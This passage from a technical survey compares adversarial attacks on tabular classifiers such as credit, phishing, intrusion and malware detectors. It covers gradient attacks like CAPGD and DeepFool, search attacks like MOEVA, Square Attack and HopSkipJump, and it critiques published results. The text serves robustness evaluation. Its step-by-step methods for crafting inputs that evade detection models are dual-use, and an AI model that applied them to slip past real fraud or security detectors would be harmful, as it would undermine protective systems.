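or about $2,160 more income and 1.35 points less utilisation. The L2 length is 0.025, compared with 0.071 for the FGSM step. DeepFool then multiplies the change by 1.02, because r alone only reaches the boundary. For a network, it replaces f with its tangent at the current row, moves to where the tangent is zero, and repeats until the class changes. This is not guaranteed to find the true minimum. On image networks, DeepFool's changes were on average five times shorter than FGSM's, although Moosavi-Dezfooli and colleagues measured them in L2, which FGSM does not try to minimise.

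One run of a smallest-change attack gives robust accuracy at any budget. If the attack breaks four rows at distances of 0.02, 0.06, 0.15 and 0.40, two of them count as broken at ε = 0.1 and three at ε = 0.2. PGD needs a separate run for each budget.

DeepFool's weakness is that the altered row barely crosses the boundary. Its row for the applicant has an income of about $50,200 and a utilisation of 60.6%. If the application form rounds these to $50,000 and 61%, p rises back to 0.504 and the lender refuses her. With FGSM's row, at $53,000 and 57%, she still gets the loan. It therefore makes sense to let the attack use the whole budget when a table contains whole numbers and categories.

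LowProFool also seeks a small change, but counts a change to an important feature as larger. Ballet, Renard and colleagues (2019), in *Imperceptible Adversarial Attacks on Tabular Data*, had it minimise

L(x + r, t) + λ‖v ⊙ r‖,

where t is the class the attacker wants, v holds one weight per feature, ⊙ multiplies feature by feature, and λ sets how much the size of the change matters. The weights come from each feature's correlation with the label, as a stand-in for what a loan officer would check. If income had twice the weight of utilisation, the least noticeable way for the applicant to reach the boundary would be to add about $1,170 of income and cut utilisation by 2.9 points. This is longer than DeepFool's change in plain L2 (0.032 against 0.025), but it alters income less.

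Ballet and colleagues tested LowProFool on neural networks for four credit datasets. It succeeded on almost 95% of rows in three of them and 86% in the fourth, while DeepFool succeeded on about 100% and FGSM on 0% to 59%. These rates come from an easy setting in which LowProFool had no distance limit and did not have to preserve relations between features. The experiment also dropped unordered categories and treated whole numbers as continuous.

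### CPGD and its shrinking steps

CPGD, which the previous section called C-PGD, follows the gradient of L′, the loss minus the constraint penalties. Its step size follows a fixed schedule. At iteration k out of K,

ηₖ = ε · 10^−(1 + ⌊k / ⌊K/7⌋⌋),

where ⌊ ⌋ means rounding down. Simonetto and colleagues ran it for K = 10 iterations when they compared it with CAPGD. Then K/7 rounds down to 1, and the exponent grows at every iteration, so the steps are 0.1ε, 0.01ε, 0.001ε and so on. If the attack scales the gradient to length 1, as L2 attacks usually do, all ten steps add up to only 0.11ε. CPGD then explores about a ninth of the distance it may cover, apart from any movement that repair adds. With K = 70 it would take ten steps at each size and could reach the edge of the budget.

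### How CAPGD works

CAPGD keeps the penalised loss L′ and changes how the attack moves. It takes the new rules mostly from Auto-PGD, an attack on image classifiers by Croce and Hein (2020), in *Reliable Evaluation of Adversarial Robustness with an Ensemble of Diverse Parameter-free Attacks*. CAPGD runs twice, once from the original row and once from a random row within the budget, because a single start can get stuck among invalid rows. Each iteration then goes as follows:

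1. Take a gradient step and project it back into the budget: u = Π(xₖ + η∇L′(xₖ)).
2. Combine it with the previous move: xₖ₊₁ = Π(xₖ + 0.75(u − xₖ) + 0.25(xₖ − xₖ₋₁)).
3. Repair the row.
4. Store the row if its L′ is the highest so far.
5. At certain checkpoints, decide whether to halve η.

The momentum weight of 0.75 applies to the new gradient step, and the remaining 0.25 applies to the previous move. If a feature has gone from 0.40 to 0.44 and the gradient step would move it to 0.50, the next value is 0.44 + 0.75 × 0.06 + 0.25 × 0.04 = 0.495.

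The step size η starts at 2ε, which is the width of the whole permitted region, so the attack can cross it in one move. CAPGD halves η at a checkpoint if either of these conditions holds:

- Fewer than 75% of the updates since the last checkpoint raised L′.
- The attack did not halve η at the last checkpoint, and the best L′ has not improved since then.

The paper's text reverses the 75% condition, halving the step size when *at least* 75% of the updates raised the loss. In the accompanying equation (number 5 in the preprint by Simonetto and colleagues, number 7 in the published version), the step size is halved when fewer than 75% did. The equation is the one to follow, because Croce and Hein keep the step size when at least 75% of updates succeed, and there is no reason to reduce it while the attack is making progress.

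With ten iterations, the checkpoints fall after steps 3, 5, 6, 7, 8 and 9. Each interval between checkpoints contains at most three updates, so meeting the 75% threshold requires every update to succeed. A single unsuccessful update therefore halves the step size at the next checkpoint.

Auto-PGD returns to the best row found so far whenever it halves its step size, but the published pseudocode for CAPGD omits this. The pseudocode also returns the row with the highest L′, which may be invalid. Suppose the attack finds a valid row that fools the model with a loss of 0.8, and later an invalid one with a loss of 1.5 and a penalty of 0.3. It returns the invalid row, because that row's L′ is 1.2 and the valid row's is 0.8, and the evaluator records a failed attack. Implementers can avoid this by checking every row the attack visits for validity and misclassification, which takes little extra computation.

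### Results of the three attacks for tables

Simonetto and colleagues compared LowProFool, CPGD and CAPGD on four datasets and five networks, with an L2 budget of 0.5. Each cell lists clean accuracy, robust accuracy under CPGD and robust accuracy under CAPGD, in percent.

| Network | URL (phishing) | LCLD (credit) | WiDS (intensive care) |
|---|---|---|---|
| TabTransformer | 93.6 / 91.9 / 10.9 | 69.5 / 69.5 / 27.1 | 75.5 / 75.2 / 48.0 |
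| RLN | 94.4 / 92.8 / 12.6 | 68.3 / 68.3 / 0.2 | 77.5 / 77.3 / 61.8 |
| VIME | 92.5 / 90.7 / 56.3 | 67.0 / 67.0 / 2.6 | 72.3 / 71.5 / 51.4 |
| STG | 93.3 / 93.3 / 72.6 | 66.4 / 66.4 / 55.5 | 77.6 / 77.5 / 65.1 |
| TabNet | 93.4 / 88.5 / 19.3 | 67.4 / 67.4 / 6.3 | 79.7 / 76.0 / 10.2 |

On CTU, none of the three attacks lowered the accuracy of any network. LowProFool lowered accuracy in only one of the 20 cases, from 69.5% to 69.2% for TabTransformer on LCLD, despite running for 20,000 iterations. Testing RLN on credit data with only LowProFool and CPGD would have given a robust accuracy of 68.3%, equal to its clean accuracy, whereas CAPGD lowered it to 0.2%.

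Across all datasets, networks and five random seeds, CAPGD fooled the model on 6,597 original rows where both CPGD and LowProFool failed (counting a row once for each network). CPGD succeeded on 132 rows and LowProFool on 3, and CAPGD also succeeded on all of these. Running all three attacks therefore gives the same per-row worst case as running CAPGD alone. The number of attacks in an evaluation is a poor measure of its strength if they all belong to one family.

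This doesn't show that adaptive steps always lower robust accuracy by 80 points. Simonetto and colleagues also tested CAPGD with one component removed at a time. For TabTransformer on URL, robust accuracy was 12.6% without the random start and 34.6% without the adaptive step, compared with 91.9% for CPGD, which has neither. Either change therefore produces most of the improvement over CPGD, which suggests that CPGD's main problem was staying too close to the original row. On LCLD, the starting points mattered more. TabNet's robust accuracy rose from 6.3% to 33.1% when CAPGD could not start from the original row.

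On images, Croce and Hein found that adapting the step size had only a small advantage over ordinary PGD with reasonable fixed step sizes. Average robust accuracy was 54.84% under the best fixed setting and 54.00% under Auto-PGD. CPGD with 70 iterations would probably have done better than the table suggests, though it would still lack CAPGD's random start.

### What stops gradient attacks on tables

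Dyrmishi and colleagues trace 13 of the 19 gradient attacks on tabular models back to attacks on images. A pixel value is still valid after a small change, but many tabular features can't change by a small amount and stay valid.

Rounding after each step can prevent a gradient attack from changing a categorical or whole-number feature. Suppose the attack follows the gradient to change a loan's purpose from "car" to "medical". A step of 0.1 gives 0.9 for "car" and 0.1 for "medical". If the attack then keeps only the category with the larger value, the purpose returns to "car" and the next step starts from the same place. Similarly, a count of open accounts that moves from 5 to 5.3 is rounded back to 5. The derivative can also be wrong about the effect of the full switch, because it measures the effect of a very small change from "car" towards "medical".

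Some attacks work around this. One in the review by Dyrmishi and colleagues treats each category as a set of probabilities and estimates the expected gradient. Another computes gradients on embeddings, the lists of numbers a network uses to represent categories, and then tries real replacement categories one by one, so it is partly a search attack.

**Flat regions.** If a lender sorts income into bands before passing it to the network, a raise that stays within a band doesn't change the network's output. The derivative with respect to income is therefore zero, so FGSM doesn't change income, even if moving up one band would get the loan approved. Decision trees have this problem with every feature.

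A very confident network can also look flat. Multiplying every number in the applicant's model by 200 leaves its decisions unchanged but makes her z 24. Her p is then within about 0.00000000004 of 1, and single-precision arithmetic rounds it to 1. The factor (p − 1) in the derivative becomes zero, so the attack has no direction to follow. Croce and Hein saw this on an image network that PGD could hardly attack until they divided its outputs by a constant.

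One remedy is to maximise the highest wrong-class score minus the correct-class score, without converting the scores to probabilities. Croce and Hein prefer to divide this difference by the gap between the highest and third-highest scores, so that rescaling the scores has no effect. That requires at least three classes, and the four datasets here each have only two, so the plain difference is the practical choice.

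**Separate valid regions.** In LCLD a loan must run for 36 or 60 months. The penalty for a term T is the distance to the nearer of the two:

penalty = min(|T − 36|, |T − 60|)

The penalty rises between 36 and 48 months, then falls. It pushes an attack that moves one month at a time back toward 36 unless the loss rises faster than the penalty. A single step of more than 12 months would get past the 48-month peak, provided the budget allows the full change of 24. This is one reason to start with large steps and from more than one row. Neither helps much when hundreds of relations have to hold at once, as in CTU.

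### When to start with a gradient attack

A gradient attack is the right first choice when the evaluator can compute the model's derivatives, most of the changeable features are continuous, and repair can handle most of the relations. The main reason is speed. In experiments by Simonetto and colleagues, CAPGD took 1 to 9 seconds per network and dataset, while the search attack MOEVA took 48 to 165 seconds. On phishing data, CAPGD broke most of TabTransformer's rows in about a second, leaving far fewer rows for a slower attack.

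The minimum version depends on the model and the constraints:

| Case | Minimum gradient attack |
|---|---|
| Logistic regression, L∞ budget, only fixed features and ranges | FGSM with clipping, which is exact |
| Neural network, no relations between features | Auto-PGD, or PGD with several step sizes and random starts |
| Neural network, relations between features | CAPGD, with a validity check on every row it visits |

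Ten iterations is a low setting for CAPGD. When Simonetto and colleagues raised it to 100 and still ran MOEVA on the surviving rows, robust accuracy fell by up to about four points. The drop for CAPGD alone could be larger, since MOEVA may already have broken some of the rows that the extra iterations would break. A run with 100 iterations takes a few seconds, which is practical for most evaluations.

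LowProFool and DeepFool are still useful for measuring how small or inconspicuous a successful change can be. As run in these experiments, neither LowProFool nor CPGD is strong enough to support a claim that a model is robust. If robust accuracy under CAPGD is at or near clean accuracy, the evaluator should suspect the attack first and run a search attack on the same rows.

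## Choosing a search attack

Search attacks differ first in which model outputs they need. ZOO, Square Attack, MOEVA and BF* use the predicted probabilities, while Boundary Attack and HopSkipJump use only the predicted class.

A probability gives the attack much more information per query than a label does. If the loan applicant raises her stated income from $48,000 to $49,000, her predicted probability of default falls from 0.53 to 0.52. The attack can use that drop to detect that the change helped, even though the label is "refused" both times. Evaluators usually have access to the probabilities even when real applicants don't, and it makes sense to use them when looking for the worst case.

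### ZOO

ZOO estimates the gradient from the model's outputs. It changes one feature at a time by a small amount τ and measures how much the loss changes:

gⱼ ≈ (L(x + τeⱼ) − L(x)) / τ

Here eⱼ means that only feature j changes. In the version Rajhans and Khawarev use, the attack then moves every feature one step in the direction of its estimate's sign and starts again from the new row.

For the applicant, raising income by 0.01 ($1,000) increases the loss from 0.635 to 0.654, so the estimate is 1.90, compared with an exact derivative of 1.88. A smaller τ is more accurate in theory, but it can fail if the system rounds its outputs. With τ = 0.001, the probability falls only from 0.530 to 0.529, and a system that reports two decimals returns 0.53 both times, so the estimate is zero. A larger τ is therefore one of the first things to try when ZOO makes no progress.

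Each step of the attack takes one query per feature plus one for the current row. Rajhans and Khawarev ran 20 steps, so they needed 20(d + 1) queries for d features, which came to 220 on a network dataset with 10 features and 1,680 on one with 83. With the same number of steps, the botnet dataset CTU would need 8,660 queries because it has 432 changeable features.

Like gradient attacks, ZOO also works poorly on categories, whole numbers and flat regions, which is why it fails on XGBoost. If the evaluator can compute the model's derivatives, PGD can use their exact values, with far fewer model calls than ZOO needs to estimate them.

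### Square Attack

Square Attack makes random changes and keeps those that help. Andriushchenko, Croce and colleagues (2019), in *Square Attack*, designed it for images. It minimises a margin, which *On the Robustness of Kolmogorov-Arnold Networks* (2024) writes as

f_y(x) − max f_k(x), taken over the wrong classes k,

where f_y is the model's score for the correct class. The margin becomes negative once the model is fooled. Under an L∞ budget the attack works as follows:

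1. Move the features up or down at random, each by the full ε.
2. Pick a block of features and draw new directions for it.
3. Query the model, and keep the new row if the margin has fallen.
4. Repeat, making the blocks smaller on a fixed schedule.

Suppose the first draw for the applicant, with ε = 0.05, lowers both income and utilisation. Her probability of default rises to 0.55. The next proposal raises income instead and still lowers utilisation, giving a row with an income of $53,000 and a utilisation of 57%. The probability falls to 0.45, and the lender approves the loan. FGSM found the same row using the gradient.

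The attack always uses the full budget, so it can move a feature past a flat region in one step. But it may miss an adversarial row that needs a smaller change, for example when a model approves only applicants whose incomes fall in a middle band.

On images, the blocks are squares of neighbouring pixels. *Evaluation of Four Black-box Adversarial Attacks and Some Query-efficient Improvement Analysis* (2022) explains that square blocks suit networks with convolutional filters, which read an image in small patches. The columns of a table usually have no meaningful order, so an implementer has to decide what a block is, for example a run of adjacent columns or a random set of columns.

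If an attack changes runs of adjacent columns rather than random sets, a model's robustness score can depend on the order of the columns. Suppose a table has 28 columns, the attack changes blocks of four, and the model changes its decision only if income and utilisation move together. If those two columns are adjacent in the middle of the table, 3 of the 25 possible runs (12%) contain both. If they are more than three columns apart, no run contains both. A random set of four contains both with probability (4 × 3) / (28 × 27), or about 1.6%, wherever the columns are.

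Rajhans and Khawarev describe their changes as square-shaped and set the initial fraction of changed features to 0.5, but they do not define what a square means for a row of a table. Changing random sets of features is the safer default. An evaluator whose only implementation changes adjacent columns can shuffle the columns between runs and restore their original order before each query.

Square Attack also needs changes to respect constraints. For a categorical feature, a proposal should replace the current category with another. For relations between features, the attack can repair each proposal before querying the model and reject any row that is still invalid. Rajhans and Khawarev made neither change, so their scores may count rows that could never occur.

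They also left Square Attack out of their tests on a neural network, arguing that attacks with exact gradients are strictly stronger. Such attacks are strictly stronger than ZOO, which only approximates the gradient, but not always stronger than Square Attack. Andriushchenko and colleagues report that Square Attack sometimes outperformed gradient attacks on standard image benchmarks.

### MOEVA

MOEVA keeps a population of candidate rows and scores each one on three quantities, all of which it tries to minimise:

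- g₁, the model's probability for the correct class
- g₂, the distance from the original row
- g₃, the sum of the constraint penalties.

A row succeeds if g₁ is below the decision threshold, g₂ is at most ε and g₃ is zero. Simonetto and colleagues describe the search in their 2021 framework:

1. Fill the population with copies of the original row. This worked better than random rows in their preliminary tests, because the original already satisfies the constraints.
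2. Choose pairs of parent rows and swap a stretch of features between them (crossover).
3. Change some features of the resulting rows at random (mutation), leaving fixed features alone and staying within ranges.
4. Score the new rows.
5. Keep the rows that no other row dominates. One row dominates another if it is at least as good on all three scores and better on at least one. If places remain, fill them from the next-best layer, choosing rows that represent different compromises between the scores.
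6. Repeat for a set number of generations.

The paper describes step 2 in two ways. In the main text, MOEVA selects parents through small tournaments that favour dominant rows, but in the appendix it selects them at random. Anyone reimplementing MOEVA should check the published code.

**A worked example.** Suppose the lender's model also uses the purpose of the loan, and "home improvement" lowers the applicant's score z by 0.10 compared with "medical". The lender offers home-improvement loans only to people who earn at least $49,000. The evaluator caps her stated income at $50,000, counts a switch of purpose as a distance of 0.05, and sets ε to 0.10. After one round of mutation the population is:

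| Row | Income | Purpose | g₁ (probability of default) | g₂ (distance) | g₃ (penalty) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A, original | $48,000 | medical | 0.530 | 0 | 0 |
| B | $50,000 | medical | 0.510 | 0.02 | 0 |
| C | $48,000 | home improvement | 0.505 | 0.05 | 0.01 |
| D | $47,000 | medical | 0.540 | 0.01 | 0 |

If only three candidates can be kept, D is dropped, because A has a lower probability of default and a smaller distance with the same penalty. C is invalid, since the applicant's income is $1,000 too low for that purpose, but it is kept because it has the lowest probability of default.

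Crossover then combines the income from B ($50,000) with the purpose from C ("home improvement"). The new row has a probability of default of 0.485, a distance of 0.07 and a penalty of zero, so the attack has succeeded. Neither change would have been enough alone. An attack that immediately discarded every invalid row would have lost C and its new purpose.

The category should stay in a single column during the search. Crossover on one-hot columns could cut between the "medical" and "home improvement" columns and produce a loan with two purposes or none.

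Keeping the three scores separate also spares the user from deciding how to weight a broken constraint against a lower probability. Dyrmishi and colleagues note that CoEvA2, an earlier genetic attack on credit scoring, required its user to set such weights by hand.

But the search can still end with rows that are good on some scores and bad on others. On a random forest that detects malware, MOEVA found a valid row within the budget for 100% of the programs and a row that fooled the model for 100%, but a single row that met both requirements for only 39.3%. All three percentages are worth reporting because the last one alone doesn't show which requirement the attack struggled with.

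### BF*

BF* treats the attack as a search through a graph. Each node is a version of the row, and each edge is one allowed edit, such as changing the purpose of the loan or moving income to another band. An edge can also have a cost. The search starts at the original row and repeats three steps:

1. Take the most promising row in the queue.
2. Generate every row that is one edit away, and query the model on each.
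3. Add these rows to the queue, ranked by a score such as the fall in probability per unit of cost.

It stops when a row fools the model or when it reaches a limit.

Search attacks suit categorical features well because every edit leads to a real category and nothing needs rounding. Numerical features are harder because the search must first divide them into bins. Simonetto and colleagues used 150 bins and at most 100 iterations in their 2024 study. If an edit can move a feature to any other bin, a row with 20 numerical features has 20 × 149 = 2,980 neighbours, and 100 iterations could take 298,000 queries. Using fewer bins reduces the number of queries, but the search may skip values that would have worked.

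In that study, BF* lowered robust accuracy less than MOEVA in 17 of 20 cases. They tied in two, and BF* did better in one, the STG network on credit data, where robust accuracy was 53.0% under BF* and 55.4% under MOEVA. BF* barely had an effect on phishing data, where TabTransformer's robust accuracy was 93.2% under BF* and 18.2% under MOEVA. However, BF* doesn't support relations between features, so some of its rows may have fooled the model but counted as failures because they violated those relations. The comparison is a fair test of the two programs on constrained data, but it doesn't show that graph search is worse than evolutionary search in general.

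Simonetto and colleagues wrote in 2021 that this kind of graph search works only with linear models, but in 2024 they ran BF* on five neural networks. The earlier statement probably refers to the guarantee that the search returns the lowest-cost adversarial row. The search needs a lower bound on the remaining cost to give that guarantee quickly, and this bound is easy to calculate for a linear model.

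### Boundary Attack and HopSkipJump

When the model returns only labels, small changes to the original row usually give the attack no information. Boundary Attack therefore starts from a row that the model already puts in the wrong class and moves it closer to the original. In each round it takes a random sideways step, followed by a small step towards the original row. It keeps the result if the label is still wrong.

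HopSkipJump chooses its queries more systematically. Suppose it starts from another applicant, with an income of $70,000 and a utilisation of 30%, whose loan the lender would approve.

1. Search between the two rows by halving. The midpoint, at $59,000 and 46%, is approved, so the attack next tries halfway between that row and the refused applicant. It soon reaches the boundary near $49,600 and 59.7%.
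2. Take small random steps u₁, …, u_B from that point, and query the label after each.
3. Estimate the direction that leads into the approved region by averaging the steps, with a plus sign for approvals and a minus sign for refusals:

   direction ≈ (1/B) Σ φ_b u_b, where φ_b is +1 or −1.

4. Move some way in that direction, then return to step 1 from the new row.

The estimate gets worse as the number of features d grows. If the boundary is flat and the random steps all have the same length, the cosine between the estimated and true directions is roughly

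1 / √(1 + (πd/2 − 1) / B).

A cosine of 1 means a perfect estimate and 0 means an unrelated direction. With the 20 steps per round that Rajhans and Khawarev use, the formula gives 0.76 for 10 features, 0.46 for 48 and 0.17 for the 432 changeable features in CTU. With 1,000 steps, the value for 48 features rises to 0.96.

Their results only partly fit this. The table shows how much higher the Robustness Index was under HopSkipJump than under Square Attack, so a larger number means HopSkipJump was weaker relative to Square Attack.

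| Dataset | Features | XGBoost | Random forest |
|---|---|---|---|
| NF-ToN-IoT (network traffic) | 10 | 0.056 | 0.035 |
| UNSW-NB15 (network traffic) | 43 | 0.507 | 0.660 |
| Phishing | 48 | 0.291 | 0.012 |
| HIKARI-2021 (encrypted traffic) | 83 | 0.456 | 0.127 |

Rajhans and Khawarev's own figures show the largest XGBoost gap on UNSW-NB15, but their text says it is on HIKARI-2021, which would support a steady effect of the number of features. On phishing data, the random forest has almost no gap even though the dataset has 48 features. Feature count probably matters, but the four datasets also differ in many other ways, so they can't show how much.

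Both label-only attacks have trouble with tables because a point between two valid rows may be invalid. No valid loan purpose lies halfway between "car" and "medical". Relations between columns can also fail. For example, two 36-month loans of $10,000 at monthly rates of 1% and 2% have instalments of $332.14 and $392.33. Their midpoint has a rate of 1.5% and an instalment of $362.24, but the correct instalment at that rate is $361.52. Linear rules such as "open accounts ≤ total accounts" hold at every point between two valid rows, though they may fail once the attack rounds the values.

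According to Dyrmishi and colleagues, Cartella and colleagues adapted ZOO, Boundary Attack and HopSkipJump to fraud detection by adding strict type checks and a distance that reflects how likely a human is to inspect each feature. These changes help the attacks handle categories and whole numbers, but Simonetto and colleagues list the attacks as not supporting relations between features.

### Boundary on the Table

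*Boundary on the Table* (Kazoom, Ratzabi and colleagues, 2025) describes a more recent label-only attack, designed for tables that mix numbers and categories. The attack uses SHAP values to estimate how much each feature contributed to a prediction, and changes the influential features more often. It adds random noise to numbers and replaces categories with others that have similar SHAP values. It widens these changes until the label flips, then halves the distance between the last correctly classified row and the first misclassified one. Finally, it moves features back towards their original values one at a time, as long as the label stays wrong.

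Kazoom and colleagues tested the attack on five datasets: credit card approval, forest cover type, Titanic survival, Balance-Scale and Tic-Tac-Toe. They attacked logistic regression, a decision tree, a random forest, XGBoost, CatBoost, the tabular foundation model TabPFN, and the language model RoBERTa with and without fine-tuning. Across the 40 combinations of dataset and model, success rates ranged from 95.4% to 100%, and the average number of iterations ranged from 3.3 to 10.

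These rates provide little evidence about robustness. The experiments set no perturbation budget, and a large enough change can move almost any row into a different predicted class. The correct class may also change. In Balance-Scale, the label is the way a scale tips, which is determined exactly by the weights and distances. A weight of 2 at distance 3 on the left outweighs a weight of 1 at distance 5 on the right. If the attack changes the right weight to 2, the scale tips right, and a model that changes its answer accordingly is correct. The same problem affects Tic-Tac-Toe, where changing a square can change who won.

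Some of the models were also inaccurate before any attack. RoBERTa without fine-tuning had a clean accuracy of 22.5% on Tic-Tac-Toe, which has two classes. Random guessing would have been more accurate, so an attack success rate of 100% against this model is not informative.

The paper's claim that the attack needs few queries is hard to check because the paper reports iterations, and one iteration can involve several queries. The cap was 10 iterations, and the average was also 10 in 14 of the 40 cases, so no row in those cases finished early even though more than 95% of the attacks succeeded. Computing SHAP values adds more queries. For comparison, Rajhans and Khawarev explain their neural network with 200 feature combinations and 100 background rows, or about 20,000 model evaluations per explained row. SHAP also normally uses probabilities or the model's internals, which a label-only attacker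 doesn't have.

The method keeps each feature within its range and type. Kazoom and colleagues say it also enforces business rules, but they give no procedure for relations between features and don't report how many of the final rows were valid. They compare their success rates with figures from earlier papers, whose models had different clean accuracies. To make the attack useful in an evaluation, an evaluator would need to add a distance limit and a validity check, and count every query, including those for SHAP.

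### Settings, running time and random seeds

Search attacks have more settings than CAPGD, which needs only a number of iterations. MOEVA has a population size, a number of new rows per generation, a number of generations and a mutation rate. Simonetto and colleagues wrote in 2021 that MOEVA needs no tuning, but in 2024 they criticised it for needing a lot. In the 2024 study they used the same settings in all 20 cases, and MOEVA was still the strongest search attack in most of them. The default settings are therefore a reasonable start, but a model may withstand them only because the search was too short.

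MOEVA's running time is fairly predictable because every row gets the same number of generations. BF* took from 12 to 10,472 seconds (nearly three hours) per network and dataset. Its longest run was on TabNet with intensive-care data, where MOEVA took 77 seconds. On phishing data, BF* was faster than MOEVA for four of the five networks, though it successfully attacked very few rows.

Random seeds usually had little effect on MOEVA. The reported spread in robust accuracy was at most 1.5 points in 19 of the 20 cases, and the exception was VIME on botnet traffic, at 40.8% ± 4.7. BF* had no spread because it makes no random choices, so its lack of spread isn't evidence that its results are more accurate.

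Rajhans and Khawarev repeated their Square Attack comparison with five seeds. On phishing data, the gap between ZOO and Square Attack on XGBoost was 0.575 ± 0.029, compared with 0.618 in their single run. Each seed changed the data split, the model and the attacked rows together, so the spread doesn't measure the attack's randomness alone. To measure that, an evaluator should keep the model and rows fixed and change only the attack's seed. Recording which rows each run breaks is also useful, because a row is not safe if any run breaks it.

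### Which search attack to run

If the evaluator has access to the model's output probabilities and the features are mostly numerical with simple ranges, Square Attack is a good first choice. It has few settings, and in experiments by Rajhans and Khawarev, 150 queries per row were enough to find adversarial examples for many rows. Additional queries take little compute on most tabular models, so there is little reason to stop at 150.

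MOEVA suits data with **strict relations between features**. It is the only pure search attack in the 2024 survey by Simonetto and colleagues that has public code and supports such relations. Random mutation still handles equations poorly, because nearly every change to a loan amount breaks the instalment formula. Repairing each new row before scoring it, as CAPGD does, avoids wasting most of the queries.

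When a dataset has many categorical features and few numerical ones, counting the possible edits helps in choosing an attack. Ten features with eight categories each allow 70 changes to one feature and 2,205 changes to two. Trying all 2,275 takes fewer queries than a standard MOEVA run, needs only the model's predicted labels, and shows for certain whether any change to one or two features fools the model. Changes to three features add another 41,160, which makes BF* or MOEVA more practical.

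If only labels are available, HopSkipJump is the usual choice for numerical features. It needs far more than 20 random steps per round when the table is wide. It also needs a starting row in the wrong class with the same fixed features as the original, such as date of birth. Otherwise, the search between the two rows changes features that the attacker cannot change. For a refused loan applicant, one way to get such a row is to copy the changeable features from a correctly approved applicant into the refused applicant's row, then check that the result is valid and that the lender would approve it.

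## Matching attacks to the kind of model

An attack that breaks one kind of model can fail completely on another. The clearest example is a gradient-based attack on a tree ensemble. The ensemble's output changes in jumps and is flat between them, so the gradient is zero almost everywhere and doesn't show which changes to the input would alter the prediction.

### Why ZOO fails on XGBoost

Suppose the lender's model is a single tree with one split. It gives applicants with an income below $50,000 a 0.53 probability of default, and everyone else 0.45. To estimate the slope of the loss, ZOO raises the applicant's income from $48,000 to $49,000. Both incomes fall in the same leaf, the group of rows that get the same output, and the estimate is

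(L($49,000) − L($48,000)) / 0.01 = (0.635 − 0.635) / 0.01 = 0.

ZOO therefore leaves her income unchanged. With ε = 0.05, ZOO could have raised her income to $53,000, and the lender would have approved the loan. A wider probe would have found the split, because a change of $3,000 increases the loss to 0.799 and gives a gradient estimate of about 5.5.

XGBoost adds up many trees, so a few probes cross a threshold by chance, but most don't. Rajhans and Khawarev compared ZOO with HopSkipJump and Square Attack, which don't estimate slopes of the loss. The table gives the Robustness Index under each attack, where a lower number means a stronger attack.

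| Dataset | Model | Clean accuracy | ZOO | HopSkipJump | Square Attack |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Phishing | XGBoost | 0.981 | 0.980 | 0.653 | 0.362 |
| Phishing | random forest | 0.977 | 0.915 | 0.805 | 0.793 |
| UNSW-NB15 | XGBoost | 0.974 | 0.886 | 0.806 | 0.299 |
| UNSW-NB15 | random forest | 0.964 | 0.806 | 0.844 | 0.184 |
| NF-ToN-IoT | XGBoost | 0.998 | 0.973 | 0.516 | 0.460 |
| NF-ToN-IoT | random forest | 0.998 | 0.679 | 0.517 | 0.482 |
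| HIKARI-2021 | XGBoost | 0.999 | 0.997 | 0.894 | 0.438 |
| HIKARI-2021 | random forest | 0.998 | 0.654 | 0.619 | 0.492 |

ZOO found fewer adversarial examples than Square Attack despite using more queries. Phishing rows have 48 features, so ZOO used 20 × 49 = 980 queries per row at each perturbation budget, while Square Attack used 150. The gap between the two attacks on XGBoost was also stable across datasets, with five-seed averages between 0.534 and 0.575.

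ZOO did better on random forests. A forest's output also changes in steps, but averaging 200 deep trees produces many small steps, so a probe is more likely to cross one. Rajhans and Khawarev also claim that ZOO gets weaker on forests as the number of features grows, citing an index of 0.949 on UNSW-NB15. Their results table doesn't support this, because it lists 0.806 for that case and the lowest index of the four is on HIKARI-2021, which has the most features (83).

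They also tested whether ZOO needs even more queries. In one experiment, they varied the share of features ZOO probed from 12% to 100%, and XGBoost's index on phishing data stayed at 0.970. In another, they raised the number of steps from 20 to 200 (9,800 queries per row), and the index stayed at 0.920. On UNSW-NB15, probing more features helped, lowering the index from 0.964 to 0.852, but extra steps had no consistent effect.

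Rajhans and Khawarev conclude that the failure is intrinsic to XGBoost's flat output. That conclusion is slightly too strong, because neither experiment widened the probe, and a wider probe finds the split in the one-split tree. An evaluator who has to use ZOO on trees should try probes as wide as the perturbation budget. With probes that wide, ZOO is close to a search that tests one feature at a time.

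### How far the comparison can be trusted

The sample sizes are small but large enough for the main result. Near an accuracy of 0.5, the standard error is about 0.03 with the 300 rows used for ZOO and Square Attack, and about 0.05 with the 120 used for HopSkipJump. The difference between 0.653 and 0.362 is several times larger than either error, while the random forest's difference between 0.805 and 0.793 is smaller than both.

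Impossible rows are a bigger concern, since none of the attacks enforced constraints. The paper describes the 48 phishing features as binary or ternary. A binary feature has a standard deviation of at most 0.5, so the largest budget, 0.3 standard deviations, allows a change of at most 0.15. That can turn a 1 into 0.85 but never into 0. If the description is right, every successful attack on the phishing data used values that no web page can have. (The paper also says that some of these features take a wide range of values, so the true share is unclear.)

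Such values can have a large effect on a tree. A tree that splits at 0.5 treats 0.85 like 1, while one that tests whether the feature is below 1 treats it like 0. Tree-building software differs in where it puts a threshold between two observed values, which may explain part of the gap between XGBoost and the random forest.

Rajhans and Khawarev's figures could overstate or understate how hard a realistic attack would be, though the two describe them as conservative upper bounds. Allowing impossible rows makes a model look weaker than it would be in use, and a short search makes it look stronger.

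Results from constrained attacks suggest that tree models really are vulnerable. Djilani and colleagues attacked XGBoost and a random forest with CAA. Its gradient stage, CAPGD, can't attack trees, so only MOEVA contributed. XGBoost's robust accuracy fell from 97.4% to 16.3% on the URL phishing data and from 67.9% to 10.3% on the LCLD credit data. The random forest's robust accuracy fell from 95.9% to 48.3% on URL and from 64.6% to 27.5% on LCLD.

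### Gradient dependence and query efficiency

Rajhans and Khawarev explain their ranking with two properties of an attack:

- **Gradient dependence** is how much the attack relies on slopes of the model's output. ZOO depends on them entirely, and Square Attack and HopSkipJump don't use them.
- **Query efficiency** is how much the attack finds with a given number of queries, especially when a table has many features. They rate Square Attack above HopSkipJump.

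For tree ensembles, the recommended main test is Square Attack, with HopSkipJump as supporting evidence. Relying on ZOO alone is not recommended. The recommended headline figure is the index under the strongest attack.

The evidence is good for gradient dependence but weaker for query efficiency, because the study did not give the attacks equal query budgets. HopSkipJump used 160 random samples per row plus its boundary searches. It also received only labels, which are less informative than the probabilities Square Attack received.

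The guidance also leaves out constraint handling. On UNSW-NB15, the study converts the network protocol, service and connection state to numbers, so an attack can change the protocol to a number between the values of two real protocols.

### Exact attacks on trees

ZOO fails on tree ensembles because it relies on slopes and their output changes in steps. Those steps come from a finite number of leaves, so a program can analyze combinations of leaves instead.

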